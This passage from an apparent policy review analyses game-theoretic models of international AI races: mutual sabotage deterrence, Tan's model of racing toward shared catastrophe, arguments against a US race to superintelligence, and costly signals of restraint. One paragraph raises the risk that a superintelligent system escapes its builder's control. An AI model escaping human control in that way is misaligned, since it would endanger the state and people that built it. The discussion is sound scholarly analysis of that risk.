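Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has, but not whether a laboratory has found a better training method, and the last steps towards a decisive lead might happen too quickly for spies to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on hackers and insiders to find what satellites miss, but these sources would still make mistakes. In Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming, poor detection leads the stronger side to attack some countries that are not arming. A state that feared a hidden AI project would run much the same risk of attacking a rival that had none.

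Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and covert sabotage is meant to look like an ordinary failure, so a government whose project had gone wrong might blame a rival that had done nothing.

Another criticism is that there is no clear line for the leader to cross. A nuclear test happens on a particular day, but AI improves by degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues point to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. That is a more definite event than "superintelligence", but laboratories can hand research over to AI a little at a time. Krainin's work on slow power shifts suggests that a declining side considers the whole of its expected decline. Without an agreed line, it may therefore decide to strike early, while the leader thinks it is still well within the limits.

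The leader could also make its project harder to sabotage by spreading it over many sites or burying its data centres. If a rival had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten sites, it would have only a 35% chance of destroying them all. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground would take several times as long and cost far more, and that hackers and insiders could still get in. This is a good reply as long as all the sites depend on the same software or the same few people, because one act of tampering can then spoil the whole project.

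*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if defences against hackers and insiders become very good, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The leading state might wrongly doubt that its rival would bomb its territory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can.)

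Even without missiles, sabotage could lead to war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, developing better cyberattacks so that nobody has to use bombs, and making clear in advance how each side would escalate. These measures would make a single attack less destructive, but they might also make attacks more frequent, just as Snyder thought nuclear stability would make small wars more common.

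Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics more generally in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whenever a rival's AI project seemed to endanger their survival, and that the right measures could make this impulse more stable. On that view, the danger of sabotage is not an objection to MAIM, because states would resort to sabotage anyway. The argument is a persuasive reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat would stop a leading state that expected an enormous gain and thought its defences were good.

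### When both sides would share the catastrophe

MAIM rests on the assumption that the rival can stop the leader. Tan considers a race in which the rival cannot stop the leader and a failure would ruin both sides. In Tan's model, the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race, whereas in nuclear deterrence a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Two states compete to deploy AGI first. With probability a, the system does what its makers intend, and the first state to deploy it gains V. With probability 1 − a it does not, and each state loses D. Deploying costs I. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

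aV − (1 − a)D − I,

and coming second is worth

−(1 − a)D.

The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better if V exceeds I/a, however large D is. A state without a competitor would deploy only if V exceeded [I + (1 − a)D]/a. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

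| Loss to each side in a catastrophe (D) | Prize above which the sides race | Prize above which a state with no competitor deploys | Prize above which the two sides gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

*Thresholds when the system has an 80% chance of being safe (a = 0.8) and deploying it costs 1.*

If the prize is 20 and D is 100, the state that deploys first can expect to lose 5, and the other can expect to lose 20. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything. But a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy will deploy first, because it would rather lose 5 than 20.

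The third column gives the same numbers as the formula for a nuclear first strike with an 80% chance of success. In both cases, a state can avoid the danger by holding back. It cannot do so in Tan's race, because the rival's system can cause the same catastrophe and the loser has no means of retaliation to stop the rival from deploying it.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. If each side might hold back, the example becomes an assurance game, since each does best to hold back if the other does. If each is equally likely to be first when both try to deploy, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Raising D from 100 to 200 lowers this threshold to about 23%. A worse catastrophe therefore does help prevent a race, provided the two sides already have some trust in each other. Tan acknowledges a similar result in an earlier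 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, but regards it as applying before a race has started.

Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then with D at 100 it sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would race even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan also doubts that a serious but limited AI accident would slow the race. It might convince both sides that D was larger than they had thought, but D cancels out whatever its size. If each side also believed its own system was the safer one, the accident would speed up the race, because getting there before a careless rival would seem even more important.

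Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require a developer to deposit money that it would lose if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the incentive to race too early, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that if D were the ruin of a country. The states could instead agree to share the prize, of which the second state would need about 49% if D were 100.

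An agreement to share the benefits of AI faces the commitment problem. A winner with a decisive advantage would gain by keeping everything, and nobody would be strong enough to make it share. Inspections could reduce the pressure to race while both sides were far from success, because each could see that it had time to be careful. Near the end, a state might learn from inspections that it was about to lose and deploy an unsafe system at once.

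### The case against racing

Some Americans favour a race to develop AGI. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme for this modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman reply that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it.

Katzke and Futerman say the case for a race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what follows.

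If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. A project of the necessary size would be very hard to keep secret. And if the rivals have good reason to expect to win, the United States may well lose.

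A rival might also believe it could keep an attack limited. Katzke and Futerman think the option of using conventional weapons or cyberattacks could make a strike more likely, because these seem less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke full-scale retaliation.

Winning the race would also be dangerous for the winner. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The system's abilities would have to grow extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, and control is likely to be hardest during such growth. Competition would also leave less time to prepare. If the state did keep control, whoever ran the system would have immense power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power.

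A state must avoid all three dangers to gain what it hoped for. If it had a 70% chance of avoiding each, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of avoiding them all.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma", and would race only if they expected others to. This holds only if governments think the dangers are as great as Katzke and Futerman do. A government that was confident it could control its system and that its rivals would not dare to attack might still prefer to race and win, even if it were assured that others would not race.

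The proposed remedy is an agreement with verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That may be too hopeful. Patell and Guest describe AI verification methods as undeveloped and note that ruling out secret projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout a country. Inspections that intrusive could reveal military secrets or help the other side build better AI. Coe and Vaynman found that a similar problem has prevented many arms agreements.

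### Showing restraint before gaining the advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what the leader could do to earn trust. They look for ways the United States could keep its lead and still persuade its rivals that it would not use that lead to destroy their independence.

The game has three stages. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. In the first stage, the leader sends a signal with cost m. In the second, the rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its decisive advantage and, in the third stage, decides whether to exploit it.

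Each side loses c in a war. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses B, which is greater than c. An aggressive leader gains G from doing this, while a restrained one gains nothing. If the leader doesn't use its advantage, neither side gains or loses anything, apart from any loss from sending the signal.

Suppose c is 10, G is 40 and B is 50. If the signal is a sum the leader pays now whatever it does later, a restrained leader will pay up to 10 to avoid war. An aggressive leader will pay up to 50, because it avoids war and can exploit its advantage. An aggressive leader would make any payment that a restrained one would, so the rival cannot use the payment to tell them apart. Patell and Guest find the same for payments the leader is bound to make later. Kydd's gestures could work because a hostile side gave up something by making them, but here the aggressive leader has more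 to gain than the restrained one.

Losses that depend on what the leader does are more useful. If the leader would lose at least 40 by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive leader has no reason to do so. The rival then has no reason to attack, even though it still does not know which kind of leader it faces.

The signal reveals the leader's type only in an unusual case. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of losing its advantage later that it would rather fight now than leave the advantage unused. If the penalty were also at least 50, such a leader would refuse to accept the penalty, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

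If the penalty is less than 40, the rival has to judge the leader's intentions. It holds back only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is at most c/B, or 20% in the example. A new president may have different aims from the last, and overwhelming power may change a president's aims. So the rival may attack even if it believes the current president is sincere.

This threshold also explains why modest reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader will get it if so, and an 80% chance that the leader would then use it. The chance of exploitation is 24%, and the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers the chance that the leader would use the advantage from 80% to 50%, the chance of exploitation falls to 15% and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain that the advantage was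 possible and that the leader would get it, the same reassurance would leave the chance of exploitation at 50%, still far above the threshold.

Public promises are one way to impose a penalty, but Patell and Guest doubt the penalty would be large enough. Like Yoder, they are unsure that voters would enforce such promises. They add that a country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from foreign disapproval.

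They find it more promising to put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not wait to get them back before breaking its word. But the loss might not be large enough to deter it, since superintelligence might make the country so rich that it would hardly notice. The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force.

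A firmer commitment would remove the ability to attack. Developers could try to build AI that refused to help destroy another state, or weapons that worked only in response to aggression. A rival that was certain of such limits would need no further reassurance. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and the rival would also have to rule out secret systems without the limits. Even a research system that looked harmless might invent a weapon that people could then use without the system's help.

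For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. They admit that these measures may not be enough if the rival is sure that the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it.

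### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A channel between the two governments for contacts on AI was announced in September 2026.

Patell and Guest would not expect talks like these to settle much by themselves, because private assurances require no sacrifice and an aggressive government would give them too. But they think regular contact helps states work out more substantial commitments and learn whether the other side believes those commitments before it decides to attack. It may also help keep reassurances up to date as leaders and their aims change.

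A channel between the two governments could be particularly useful after an unexplained failure. If a data centre caught fire or an important training run collapsed, its owner could ask whether the other government was responsible before retaliating. The answer might be a lie, but the delay would give investigators time to look for an ordinary cause.
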